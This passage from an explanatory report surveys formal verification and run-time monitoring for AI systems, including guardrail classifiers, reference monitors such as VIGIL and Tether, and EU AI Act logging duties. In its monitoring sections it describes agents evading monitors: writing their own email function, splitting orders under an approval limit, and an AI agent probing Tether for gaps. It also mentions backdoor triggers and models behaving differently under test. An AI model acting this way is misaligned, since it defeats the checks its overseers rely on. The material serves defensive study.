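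It is hard to say how much less work proof now takes. Hickey tried to measure how much work verification added, but the ratio differed by a factor of 52 between runs, so he withdrew the figure. He is also an expert in formal methods, and says the project does not predict what others could achieve. Still, a job that once took a specialist team years now looks feasible for a few people in weeks or months, at least for a small processor.

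### Writing the specification

A specification for a licence check has to cover power cuts, replacement licences and everything else that might happen to the chip, whereas a theorem such as Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line and mathematicians agree on what it means. According to seL4's website, formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

AI has made less difference to writing formal specifications. Ho and colleagues used agents to help turn cryptographic standards into formal specifications, but experts still had to design and review the results. Those standards are public and precise, whereas negotiators may deliberately leave the wording of a new treaty vague.

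Experts on the same system can disagree about what it should guarantee. In the *Mjolnir* study, at least two Caliptra maintainers judged each of 56 reported bugs, and they agreed on only 51% of them. One maintainer gave more weight to whether an attacker could exploit the bug by itself, while another also counted missing safeguards. Of the 34 known Caliptra bugs, 15 concerned permissions, such as a missing authorisation check or a badly checked signature. A tool can find such a bug only if someone has specified who is allowed to do what.

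Hickey's procedure begins with a plain-language objective. Agents look for gaps and contradictions in it, then interview him to resolve them. He fixes the requirements before any design work starts, so nobody can later adjust them to suit the finished design. After a proof, the agents restate the result in simpler terms, and Lean checks that the restatement follows from what they proved, so it can be weaker than the proven result but not stronger. During the mathematical part of the project, the agents logged about 250 errors in designs and claims, but no incorrect proof got past Lean.

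Parties to a treaty could also test a specification by running the tool on deliberately faulty designs, much as a verifier tests a power monitor on known training runs. For example, they could submit the licence circuit that loses its stored number when the power goes off. If this design passes, the specification is missing a property. Each side could contribute its own faulty designs, and would have good reason to include the tricks it fears the other might try.

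## Formal guarantees about a model's behaviour

Engineers can say what a licence circuit should do in every state because they designed each state for a purpose. Training sets a neural network's weights without anyone assigning a purpose to each one, so a proof about the network has to start from the finished weights. Those weights and the arithmetic that uses them are fully known, however, and for a small network a tool can work out how it behaves on every input in a region.

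### How a tool verifies a network

1. **Region.** An engineer defines a set of inputs, such as every version of a photograph in which no pixel's brightness has changed by more than 1%.
2. **Bounds.** The tool calculates the highest and lowest value each neuron in the first layer could take over that region. It uses these limits to calculate the next layer's, and so on to the output.
3. **Check.** If the rule allows every output within the final limits, it holds for the whole region.

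A tool is sound if its limits always include every value the network can reach. The limits may also include values the network can't reach, so the check can fail even though the rule holds.

A simple example is a network with one input, *x*, between −1 and 1, and two neurons. Neuron A outputs *x* if *x* is positive and 0 otherwise. Neuron B outputs −*x* if *x* is negative and 0 otherwise. The network adds the two, and the rule is that the sum must never exceed 1.5. This rule holds because only one neuron can be active at a time, so the sum is at most 1.

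| Method | Limit on A | Limit on B | Limit on the sum | Proves the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate range for each neuron | 1 | 1 | 2 | No |
| Limits written as formulas in *x* | (1 + *x*) ÷ 2 | (1 − *x*) ÷ 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Region split at *x* = 0 | 1 in one half, 0 in the other | 0 in one half, 1 in the other | 1 | Yes |

The first method gives each neuron its own range, which loses the fact that both neurons depend on the same input. It fails because it allows a sum of 2, which would require *x* to be 1 and −1 at once. The formulas preserve this dependence, so *x* cancels when the tool adds them.

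Splitting the problem into cases can settle any question about a network of such neurons, given enough time. But each neuron that might be active or inactive can double the number of cases, so 300 of them could produce 2³⁰⁰. The best tools use formulas first and split only where the formulas are too loose to settle the question.

### Small networks and image classifiers

An annual competition compares these tools on the same problems. Eleven teams entered in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*), up from eight in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The table gives results for the winner, α,β-CROWN. "Refuted" means the tool found an input that breaks the rule.

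| Network | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision advice for aircraft, 300 neurons | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classifiers trained to be verifiable, hard cases | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Image transformers with two or three layers | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The aircraft networks take only five inputs, and the properties cover whole ranges of input values. When researchers first tried these problems, some took days and others never finished. In 2026 three tools solved all 186, with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

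The image results cover much less. Each proof shows that the network's label for one picture stays the same under small changes to the pixels. It doesn't apply to a different picture, or to the same object from another angle. VGG-16's size also makes its result look more general than it is. The difficulty of a proof depends less on the number of weights than on how many neurons could switch on or off under the allowed pixel changes, and some of the 18 VGG-16 problems allow only one pixel to change.

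Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it then makes more mistakes. Ladner and colleagues describe a network like this that classifies 83.5% of a standard set of small pictures correctly. It is provably stable on 66% of them when each colour value changes by up to 2 steps out of 255. A similar network trained for changes of up to 8 steps classifies 57% correctly and is provably stable on 35%.

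The tools themselves make mistakes. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, yet one established tool, NeuralSAT, gave 94 answers that the organisers counted as wrong. The winner gave one, and the runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that they had AI write the code. On the image transformers, ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while the winner reported 123. The winner's developers had proposed this benchmark and filtered out most problems with counterexamples, so the results don't establish whether ACT's extra 77 proofs are correct. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

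A proof may also not hold for the running network, because many tools model exact arithmetic while a computer rounds every result. A network that only narrowly satisfies a rule in the proof may therefore break it in practice. The organisers' long-term goal is for every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

### Why transformers are harder

A transformer, the design behind current language models, splits its input into tokens and lets each token draw on the others through a step called attention. The model gives each token a relevance score *s*, turns the scores into weights with a function called softmax, and takes a weighted average of values calculated from the tokens. (These weights are temporary and separate from the ones set in training.) With *K* tokens, the weight of token *j* is

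e^(*sⱼ*) ÷ (e^(*s*₁) + … + e^(*s_K*))

The weights always add up to 1, so raising one token's score lowers every other token's weight. A tool that gives each weight its own range loses this connection, just as the first method above lost the connection between the two neurons. The limits become looser still because the scores come from multiplying pairs of uncertain numbers, and they loosen further with each layer.

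Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, solved one part of this problem exactly. Suppose three tokens have values 1, 2 and 6, and e^*s* for each is somewhere between 1 and 2. Taken separately, each weight is at least 1 ÷ (1 + 2 + 2) = 0.2, so the weighted average is at least 0.2 × (1 + 2 + 6) = 1.8. The true minimum is higher. It always occurs with every score at one end of its range, and the tokens with the smallest values get the high scores. That leaves four combinations to try:

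| Tokens with the high score | Weighted average |
|---|---|
| None | (1 + 2 + 6) ÷ 3 = 3 |
| The first | (2 + 2 + 6) ÷ 4 = 2.5 |
| The first two | (2 + 4 + 6) ÷ 5 = 2.4 |
| All three | (2 + 4 + 12) ÷ 6 = 3 |

The exact minimum is 2.4, so a tool could now prove that the average stays above 2. It could not prove this from the earlier lower bound of 1.8. For 128 tokens, the method tries 129 combinations instead of 2¹²⁸.

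The researchers added this step to CROWN, a standard method that writes limits as formulas, and tested it on small image transformers. The easiest task was telling a handwritten 0 from a 1. When the model split each image into 16 tokens, CROWN alone found a proof for 20.3% of the correctly classified images, and the added step raised this share to 77.8%. With 49 tokens, the share rose from 46.5% to 92.5%. With all ten digits and a smaller change to the pixels, it rose from 3.3% to only 12.9%. On pictures of clothing, with a fuller transformer block, the share of all images that had a proof rose from 5.6% to 14.0%.

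These models had a single attention block, whereas a large language model has dozens and reads thousands of tokens. In artificial tests with 32 to 128 tokens, the new method gave tighter limits than an earlier one, but neither proved the property in any of the 600 trials at each length. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also proved that no method can get a tighter limit from separate score ranges alone, so further progress on this step will require tracking how the scores change together.

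### What is different about text

Changing a pixel by 1% leaves a picture looking the same, but a sentence has no equivalent small change, because replacing one word can reverse its meaning. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a method that can only query the model may, in the worst case, have to try every input. That is impossible, because with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens there are about 10⁵³ prompts of just ten tokens.

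The researchers propose converting a transformer into a weighted automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and a numerical weight on each move between them. Computer scientists already have methods for analysing such machines. The conversion covers only a one-layer transformer, and the computing resources it needs grow exponentially with the length of the text. For texts built from two pieces of up to two tokens each, it would need a table with about 10²¹ entries. The researchers have not tried it on a real model.

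Two other approaches from 2026 produced results on real language models by asking a much narrower question.

### Guarantees for guardrail classifiers

A guardrail classifier is a model that screens what users ask a chatbot or what it answers. The competition includes a very small version of the problem of verifying one, based partly on recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, which EU law requires chatbots to disclose. A separate language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 weights classifies them. Each of the 1,080 problems concerns a region around several rewordings of one sentence. The two best tools solved all of them, finding that the rule held in 418 regions and failed in 662.

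Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, applied a similar idea to larger classifiers. They trained three to detect toxic text, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. In each, a transformer turns the text into a list of numbers *x*. A final layer multiplies each number by a weight *w*, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. The classifier flags the text if the score is above a threshold. The proof covers only this final layer:

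1. The researchers ran 10,000 toxic texts through the transformer and recorded the numbers it produced.
2. They drew a box around these points, with a lower and an upper limit for each number. In a second version, they drew several smaller boxes around clusters of points.
3. They calculated the lowest score anywhere in the box, taking the lower limit where *w* is positive and the upper limit where it is negative.
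4. If that score was above the threshold, the classifier would flag every point in the box.

All three classifiers failed at both thresholds the researchers tried, whether with one box or several. These failures alone might mean little, because a box can contain points that no text produces. But some of the toxic texts used to draw the boxes scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds. These are failures on actual texts, and the researchers found them with an ordinary test. The single box contains all of those texts, so it was bound to fail too.

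The second method replaces the box with bell curves fitted to the points and calculates how much of the fitted distribution the classifier would flag.

| Classifier | Share flagged at the balanced threshold | Share flagged at a lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 90% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% | 80% |
| BERT | 55% | 100% |

BERT's 100% comes with many false positives, since 37% of the texts it flagged in the ordinary test at the lower threshold were harmless. Llama's 80% is hard to reconcile with its test results, because it caught all 100 toxic texts in the test set. This may be because the researchers had to use a simplified curve for Llama, which ignores how the numbers vary together. The percentages are exact for the fitted curves, but they are reliable only to the extent that the curves fit the data.

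Neither guarantee covers the transformer that processes the text, so neither shows that the classifier will catch a toxic message with unusual wording. They also cover only the kind of harm in the sample, so a classifier certified on toxic language would have no certificate for requests about weapons.

### Bounds on harmful answers to one prompt

A language model picks each token at random according to its probability, so it may answer a prompt safely a thousand times and harmfully the next. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) calculates limits on the chance of a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. It treats all possible answers as a tree in which each branch is a token with a known probability. If the first token has a probability of 1% and the next 2%, that path has a probability of 0.02%. If the answer is already harmful by then,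 the total chance of harm is at least 0.02%, whatever the rest of the tree contains.

The method searches for such paths and adds up their probabilities. It decides where to search by comparing the model's internal values with those typical of harmful and harmless answers. If this comparison is a poor guide, the search is less productive, but the total is still a valid lower bound on the probability of all such paths.

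The researchers tested Microsoft's Phi-4 and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B on requests that a safe model should refuse, with a budget of about 1,000 generated tokens for each setting. Ordinary sampling found no harmful answers within that budget, while the search found some in almost every setting. The search's highest lower limit on the probability of a harmful answer was about 1.3 in a million, for a Llama prompt where sampling gave an upper limit of 10%. The true probability for that prompt could therefore lie anywhere between two limits that differ by a factor of about 75,000.

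The lower limit is also stronger than the upper one, because it is proved, while the upper one is statistical, with 95% confidence. A proved upper limit would be more useful to a regulator who wants to know that a model is safe. A proved lower limit can refute a company's claim that its model never gives a certain kind of answer, but it cannot support the claim. Getting the statistical upper limit down to one in a million would take about 3.7 million sampled answers to the same prompt, all of them harmless.

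Both limits also depend on the definition of harm. In most of the experiments, an answer counted as harmful if it contained any of three listed terms. This test would wrongly flag a refusal that mentioned one of the terms and miss a dangerous answer that avoided all three.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Another approach is to prove something about an AI system's effects on the world instead of its outputs. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out this programme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. A guaranteed safe system has three components:

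- **A world model** describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- **A safety specification** states which effects are acceptable, for example as a maximum yearly probability of a certain kind of accident.
- **A verifier** produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification in the world that the model describes.

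The case for formal guarantees begins with the limits of testing. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, and users got round its safeguards within a day of release. Someone could also plant a trigger in a model that testers have no practical way to find, or a model might recognise a test and behave differently. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade.

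Small systems of this kind already exist. One benchmark in the 2026 competition uses a neural network to control a simulated drone. The specification is that the drone settles into a stable state from anywhere in a given region, and the verification tool checks whether this holds. The two leading tools solved all 80 problems, proving that the specification holds in 68 and fails in 12. The world model is a small neural network trained to approximate how the drone moves, so the proofs apply to a real drone only as far as that approximation is accurate. Engineers have to establish its accuracy by measurement.

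#### No adequate model of the world

A few equations describe a drone's motion, but nobody has a reliable model of everything a general-purpose assistant affects, including people, markets and other software. Even accurate predictions would not guarantee safety. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, reviews 163 works and concludes that errors in a system's observations, memory, planning or execution can also lead to unsafe decisions.

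Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the model will be uncertain. They propose using several models at once and making each one cautious, so that it includes more outcomes than can really happen. As with loose limits on a neuron, if the model allows for almost any outcome, a safe action can no longer be proved safe. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models simple enough to analyse formally, and cites earlier work that measures how far such a model departs from the original. Such measurements would help show when a proof still applies, but the paper presents this proposal as a vision for future agents, not a finished system.

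#### No formal definition of harm

A rule that an AI must never cause harm needs definitions of "harm" and "cause", and Dalrymple and colleagues concede that neither is easy to formalise. They point to theoretical proposals for both and suggest defining harm separately for each setting. They also propose using several specifications at once, in case one is wrong, and having society decide through collective deliberation how much risk to accept.

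Defining harm separately for each setting works where people already agree on what counts as an accident, as they do for aircraft or power stations. It works less well for the "systemic risk" in the EU AI Act, which could take forms nobody has listed. The programme's proofs are therefore limited by the quality of their specifications, as described earlier.

#### Networks too large to verify

No current tool could propagate useful bounds through a frontier model. The programme doesn't strictly require this, because its guarantee covers the whole system, including the hardware and software around the AI. For instance, a large unverified model could design a small controller, and the verifier would check only the controller.

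Dalrymple set up a programme at ARIA called Safeguarded AI to develop the three components. The FlexHEG work described earlier was also for ARIA, but it concerns what hardware is allowed to compute, not how a model behaves. The verifier has benefited most from recent progress, since AI agents can now write long proofs about working software. Writing the world model and the specification still depends much more on human judgement.

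### Which requirements can rest on proof today

| Requirement | What a proof can cover | What still rests on testing |
|---|---|---|
| A small controller stays within set limits | Every input in a defined range | Whether the model of the device is accurate |
| An image classifier tolerates small disturbances | Small pixel changes to particular pictures | New pictures and other kinds of change |
| A filter catches forbidden requests | The final layer, for the kinds of harm sampled | How the filter reads real text |
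| A chatbot never gives a forbidden answer | That the claim is false, for one prompt | That the claim is true, for any prompt |
| A frontier model poses no systemic risk | Nothing yet | Everything, along with human judgement |

A regulator could reasonably demand a proof in the first case, and for some products in the second. The proof applies to one exact set of weights, so the regulator would also need the hash check described earlier to confirm that the product contains those weights. A manufacturer that retrains the network or rounds its weights needs a new proof.

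Developers of general-purpose models could not currently comply with a law that demanded proof of safe behaviour. Legislators can demand proofs about smaller components around the model, such as the firmware that checks a licence or a monitor that blocks certain agent actions. Developers still have to use tests to meet the duty to evaluate the model itself.

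## Enforcing rules on AI agents at run time

A company that can't prove how an AI agent's model will behave can still put a separate program between the model and its tools, such as email or a file system, to check each action before it happens. Then only the program, which is much smaller than the model, and the rules it applies have to be correct.

Security engineers call such a program a reference monitor. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a trusted component that checks every security-relevant event, stops any that would violate a policy, and cannot be bypassed.

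A monitor can enforce a rule only if a violation shows up at a definite moment. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) gives the example of a rule that a company must eventually pay every valid invoice. No record of past events can show that the company broke this rule, because it might still pay tomorrow. If the rule sets a deadline of 30 days, the monitor can raise an alarm on day 31 if the invoice is still unpaid.

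### Rules over a sequence of actions

Many violations consist of steps that are harmless on their own. An agent may be allowed to read a customer database and to send emails, but an email sent to an outside address just after reading the database could be a leak. Ordinary access control grants or refuses each tool regardless of what the agent did before.

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose treating each rule as a function:

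π(agent, path so far, proposed action, shared state) = probability that the action breaks the rule

The path is everything the agent has done on the task. The shared state is a record that covers all of a company's agents. Suppose a bank must keep its advisers, who know about pending deals, apart from its traders. If an advisory agent reads deal data and then delegates a task to a trading agent, neither agent has broken a rule by itself, and the breach is visible only in the shared state.

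To combine several rules, Kaptein and colleagues calculate the chance that the action breaks at least one:

1 − (1 − π₁) × (1 − π₂) × …

Ten rules that each give a 5% chance combine to give a 40% chance, so the monitor might block an action that no single rule rates as risky. The formula treats the rules as independent. Kaptein and colleagues say current scores are closer to severity ratings than to real probabilities. Their paper is conceptual and contains no experiments. Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company that develops such a monitor.

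Rules over a path could also catch the purchasing agent described earlier, which split an order in two to avoid an approval limit. The monitor would add up all orders to the same supplier within, say, a week. Plain temporal logic can't express this because it has no arithmetic. The survey *SoK* (2026) notes the same problem with limits on a rate over a moving period, and suggests logics that include arithmetic.

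### The erasure rule

Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, turn this into a rule: after a system has erased a person's data, no later event may mention that person. In the notation used for the licence circuit, for every person *s*:

G (erasure(*s*) → X G ¬mentions(*s*))

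The X operator ("from the next step") keeps the record of the erasure from itself counting as a violation. The rule has the same form as the one that stops a chip from accepting a used licence.

A live monitor can't see future events, so it looks back instead. It blocks a proposed event if

mentions(*s*) ∧ ONCE erasure(*s*)

where ONCE means "at some earlier moment". The table applies this to a shop's customer-service agent.

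| Event | What happens | Mentions Alice | Earlier erasure | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The agent looks up an order by Alice's email address | Yes | No | Allow |
| 9 | The system records the erasure of Alice's data | Yes | No | Allow |
| 10 | The user asks the agent to read back the contact details | No | Yes | Allow |
| 11 | The agent's reply contains Alice's email address | Yes | Yes | Block |

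Events 4 and 11 contain the same email address. A filter that examines one event at a time has to allow both, which breaks the rule, or block both, which stops the agent from doing its job. The monitor can tell them apart because it has recorded event 9.

Kahani and colleagues tested this rule alongside three other rules, which covered consent, the purposes for which a company uses data, and collecting more data than necessary. They used agents for a shop, an airline, a clinic and a bank, all running on the small model GPT-4o-mini. They told the agents to carry out every request, so that the model's own refusals would not make the monitor look better. Each agent went through 400 dialogues designed to provoke violations.

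In the dialogues that used published attack prompts, agents without a monitor disclosed erased data 64% to 96% of the time. Microsoft's Presidio, which scans single messages for personal data, reduced this rate only for the airline, from 64% to 50%. The full monitor blocked every violation of all four rules and raised no false alarms in 400 harmless dialogues.

The monitor achieved that perfect score because the test gave it perfect labels showing what kinds of data each event contained. When the researchers randomly removed 10% of the labels, the monitor missed up to 12% of violations, depending on the agent and the rule. When they removed half, it missed up to 60%. Adding 10% false labels caused false alarms in up to 16% of harmless dialogues. Before installing such a monitor, a company should therefore test the labelling software on its own data.

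#### One policy in three languages

Kahani and colleagues wrote the same policy in three languages. A Python version enforces it while the agent runs. A version in Rego, a common language for access policies, lets an auditor check stored records. The third version, in temporal logic, runs on MonPoly, an independent monitoring tool.

The Python and MonPoly versions gave the same results on all 400 traces that the researchers compared, and the Python and Rego versions did so on all 720. This much agreement makes a coding error in one version unlikely, but it can't reveal a wrong label or a misreading of the law, because all three versions use the same labels and interpretation.

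The researchers tested their interpretation separately by giving a language model the text of the GDPR and asking it to judge a sample of the violations. The model agreed with their test in every erasure case but in only 71% of the consent cases, which they attribute to real ambiguity about when the law requires consent. Article 17 also makes exceptions to the right to erasure, for example where another law requires a company to keep the data, and each exception has to be written into the policy.

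### Dividing the work between a language model and logic

Instead of using a formal rule, a company could ask a language model whether the agent has complied. Alamdari and colleagues found that language models are unreliable at judging the order of events. They asked models whether one event had occurred and another had followed it. Smaller models became less accurate when about ten steps separated the events, and their accuracy dropped almost to chance as the gap grew. The largest models handled this rule well but showed a similar decline on more complicated ones.

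Alamdari and colleagues therefore have a language model label the individual events and use temporal logic to check their order. In their tests, a small model used this way detected violations at least as accurately as far larger models judging alone. The larger models included Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer models may narrow the gap. The researchers' proof that the method is sound assumes that the labeller makes no mistakes.

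VIGIL uses a language model at a different point, to translate the rules. Developers often extend agents with "skills", packages of instructions and scripts whose rules are in plain English. The system works as follows:

1. Software turns the agent's tool calls into a list of events, each with an action, its inputs, its output and whether it succeeded.
2. A language model translates each written rule into a formal statement, using only actions and values from that list.
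3. A constraint solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, compares the statement with the events.
4. If they conflict, the solver identifies the step responsible and the monitor blocks it.

In one recorded run, an agent was processing video from a moving car under a rule that required it to validate every intermediate result before using it. The agent estimated the camera's motion, then used the estimate to mark moving objects without validating it. It did validate the final file, which passed. VIGIL still detected the violation because its version of the rule requires the agent to validate the same item that it later uses.

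Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 runs, and it caught 69 of the 72 that broke a rule. AgentSpec and Progent, which check one pending action at a time, caught 34 and 40, and a language model that read the whole record caught 48. The researchers left out runs that were hard to classify, so results in ordinary use may be worse.

VIGIL's lead almost disappeared on two other benchmarks, including AgentDojo, where a single action is usually enough to reveal the violation. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) raises the related question of whether existing security benchmarks contain enough information to test multi-step rules at all. A high score on AgentDojo may be little evidence of how well a monitor enforces something like the erasure rule.

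### Monitoring effects instead of tool calls

VIGIL depends on a complete record of the agent's tool calls. In one violation it missed, the agent ran a script that created an archive and then deleted the original file without the required check in between. Both steps happened inside the script, so the record showed only that the agent had run it.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by watching what each command does to the computer. It runs the command on a disposable layer over the file system and holds back its network requests. It then uses the command's requests to the operating system to infer which files the command read, copied or tried to upload. If the policy allows all of this, the changes take effect; otherwise, Tether discards them.

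Tether also tracks sensitive data. Suppose an agent uploads a harmless status report, copies a confidential inventory into the report file and then repeats the upload. Tether allows the first upload but blocks the second, even though the commands are identical, because the file now contains confidential data.

| System | What it checks | Violations caught | Harmless runs stopped | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
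| Kahani and colleagues | Labelled events | All with perfect labels, at least 88% with a tenth missing | None with perfect labels, up to 16% with a tenth added | 1.8 microseconds per event |
| Li and colleagues | Tool calls | 96% | 10% | 4.4 seconds per run, mostly for translating the rules |
| Sistla and colleagues | Effects on files and the network | All 344 in scope | 4.7% | No figure, though tracing slowed the tests |
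| Kaptein and colleagues | The agent's path and a shared record | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The figures come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Tether's perfect detection rate applies only to runs in which it could trace every action, which excluded runs with background processes or databases. Its developers also refined the policy using runs from the same benchmarks. On the same runs, Claude Code's Auto Mode, a monitor based on a language model, caught 92% of attacks and stopped 9.7% of harmless runs.

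Sistla and colleagues then had an AI agent try to get around Tether on ten tasks. The agent succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version and in none against the third, after the researchers had fixed the gaps it exposed.

### What machine-checked proofs establish

Tether's policy has 24 rules, and any gaps in them are hard to spot by reading. Sistla and colleagues used Lean to prove seven properties of the policy for action sequences of any length, including that secret data never leaves the local machine. The proofs take as given the actions that Tether infers from operating-system requests, and this inference has been tested but not proved correct.

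McCann (2026), in *Effect-Transparent Governance for AI Workflow Architectures*, asks a more general question: does adding a monitor change what an agent's program computes? McCann models agent programs mathematically and puts a wrapper around every effect, including memory access, calls to outside tools and queries to a language model. The 454 theorems, all checked by the proof checker Rocq, include two central results:

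- **Safety.** No program can cause an effect unless a check has approved it first.
- **Transparency.** If every check gives approval, the program returns the same result as it would without the wrapper.

The second result answers the common objection that monitoring makes a system less capable. In the model, monitoring doesn't affect permitted work. After a refusal, the modelled program runs forever without returning anything, so it never returns a wrong answer. A real product would more likely report an error and let the agent try something else, and the transparency theorem doesn't cover what the agent does then.

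Neither theorem depends on what the checks look for. A monitor that approved everything would satisfy both, so the theorems don't show that the rules are good. The guarantee covers only the formal model and its interpreter, and McCann says it does not extend to compiled programs. Tests on more than 70,000 randomly generated sequences found no disagreement with the interpreter's verified specification, which is good evidence but not a proof. An outside verifier would also need attestation that the deployed system runs this monitor.

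Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, shows how much run-time enforcement can depend on the rules being checked. Koomullil's system allows an agent's action only if Lean confirms that certain conditions hold. In a file-system test, it blocked 67% of the planted unsafe actions, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden patterns, and it blocked no harmless ones. It missed the 95% target because the conditions were incomplete, not because a proof was wrong, and the log showed which conditions needed extending.

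### Violations outside the monitor's reach

Some violations leave no trace in the events a rule refers to. An agent with permission to edit a program can insert malicious code, and the monitor cannot distinguish this from any other permitted edit. Sistla and colleagues analysed runs on two benchmarks and judged that 28% of the runs on one and 22% on the other required a person or a language model to read the content. They consider these cases beyond the ability of any formal monitor. The erasure rule has a similar gap, since a reply could contain no name or address that the labeller can detect and still describe Alice precisely enough for anyone to recognise her.

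Translation can also change a rule's meaning. In the VIGIL tests, one skill restricted bulk changes to a calendar. The language model dropped the word "bulk" when translating the rule, so the monitor flagged an agent for moving a single appointment. The solver applied the translated rule correctly, but the translation was wrong. Someone who knows the original rule should therefore review each translation before the monitor uses it.

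Agents may also act outside the monitored tools. Kaptein and colleagues describe an agent that avoids the company's monitored email tool by writing its own function for sending email. They assume that the company has built its system so that the monitor covers every action, and they recommend confining any code the agent writes to a controlled environment. They also assume that agents do not plan around the monitor. An agent that knew its own risk scores could in principle choose steps that each score low but together achieve something forbidden.

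If the monitor goes down, the company has to either stop its agents or let them run unchecked. Kaptein and colleagues consider stopping them the only acceptable default where a regulation requires the guarantee that the monitor provides.

### Logging and oversight under the AI Act

Two of the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems closely match what a monitor does. Article 12 requires these systems to log their operation automatically, and Article 14 requires the human oversight described earlier. High-risk systems include those that make or support important decisions about people's rights, safety or access to services.

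When Kaptein and colleagues wrote in March 2026, these duties were due to apply from August 2026. The EU amended the Act in July, so the current date is the one in the amended text. The erasure rule is based on the GDPR, which already applies.

For Article 12, Kaptein and colleagues recommend logging the monitor's decisions and the agent's actions, along with the version of the policy in force. An auditor could then repeat each decision and get the same answer, provided the rules contain no randomness. A log alone doesn't stop an agent from breaking the rules, but it may be the only option for a company that rents an agent from a supplier and can't intercept its actions.

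Logging can conflict with erasing personal data. The monitor built by Kahani and colleagues records every event it monitors, including those it blocks, so its log would still contain Alice's email address after the shop had erased her data. Kaptein and colleagues suggest storing the decisions separately from the content of each step, with tighter access and retention rules for the content.

For Article 14, the monitor can pause an action and ask a person to approve it. This works only if there are few enough requests for the person to read. At Tether's false-alarm rate of 4.7%, a company with 10,000 harmless runs a day would get 470 unnecessary stops a day. If one run a day were a real attack, the reviewer would have to find it among those stops, and might soon be approving requests without reading them. Kaptein and colleagues warn that sending every action to a person would satisfy the letter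 of Article 14 while defeating its purpose.

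## Choosing and combining controls for a model and its deployment

Every control described so far has a gap. A power meter can't count operations, and an attestation report is weak evidence once someone has extracted the chip's key. A designer therefore has to combine controls that fail for different reasons.

### A procedure for choosing

1. **Describe the setting.** Note who holds the model's weights, who controls the chips and what kind of work the rule covers.
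2. **Identify the adversary.** Decide whether the prover is a firm, a well-resourced non-state group or a state.
3. **Estimate the cost of a missed violation.** Work out the smallest violation that matters and how quickly a prover could complete it, since this determines how often to check. A late discovery may be acceptable if the remedy is a fine. It is useless if the violation is publishing a model's weights, because nobody can recall them.
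4. **List the subgoals.** A broad rule needs all four: accurate declarations, compliant declared work, no undeclared work on known chips and no hidden chips.
5. **Find independent evidence for each subgoal.** At least one control per subgoal should still work if the prover lies.
6. **Look for shared weaknesses.** Location pings, attestation and operating licences may all depend on the security of the same chip, in which case they are closer to one control than three.

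Step 5 excludes more than it may seem to, because if a company's management decides to cheat, its declarations and software logs become unreliable together. The chip's own counters also become unreliable because, as Gargiulo and Kulp point out, software under the operator's control reads them. A meter that the verifier owns, an inspector's count of the chips and a report from a worried employee would all still be useful.

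How much redundancy is worthwhile also depends on how much harm a missed violation would do. Baker and colleagues designed their six layers so that each could in principle cover all four subgoals alone. A regulator enforcing a reporting duty may need only one layer, while rival states would want several.

### Four deployment settings

| Setting | Who controls the machines | Most useful controls | Where they stop working |
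|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model served from a cloud | The developer or a cloud company | Billing records, attestation, re-running sampled answers, checks on agents' actions | Undeclared chips, and physical attacks by the company itself |
| Model on the owner's own servers | The owner | Inspections, the verifier's own meters, operating licences | No outside company sees the work, and isolated sites can't answer pings |
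| Downloadable weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Tests before release, controls on large clusters | Small-scale use and fine-tuning after release |
| Edge devices, such as phones and cars | The user | Signed firmware, proofs about small controllers | Users have the device in their hands, and there are too many to inspect |

Enforcement is easiest in the cloud because a company other than the customer often has billing records of the work. But a customer can split a training run among several cloud companies so that none sees enough to report, and the companies would have to share records to notice the full run.

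Edge devices are the hardest setting for hardware controls. Ansari warns that security shown in data centres may not carry over to embedded processors, whose protected modes have repeatedly turned out to have design flaws. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to computing work that uses thousands of chips for months, partly because checking smaller uses could intrude on consumer hardware. A regulator can do more before a product is sold than afterwards, for instance by requiring a proof that a small controller stays within set limits.

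### Downloadable weights

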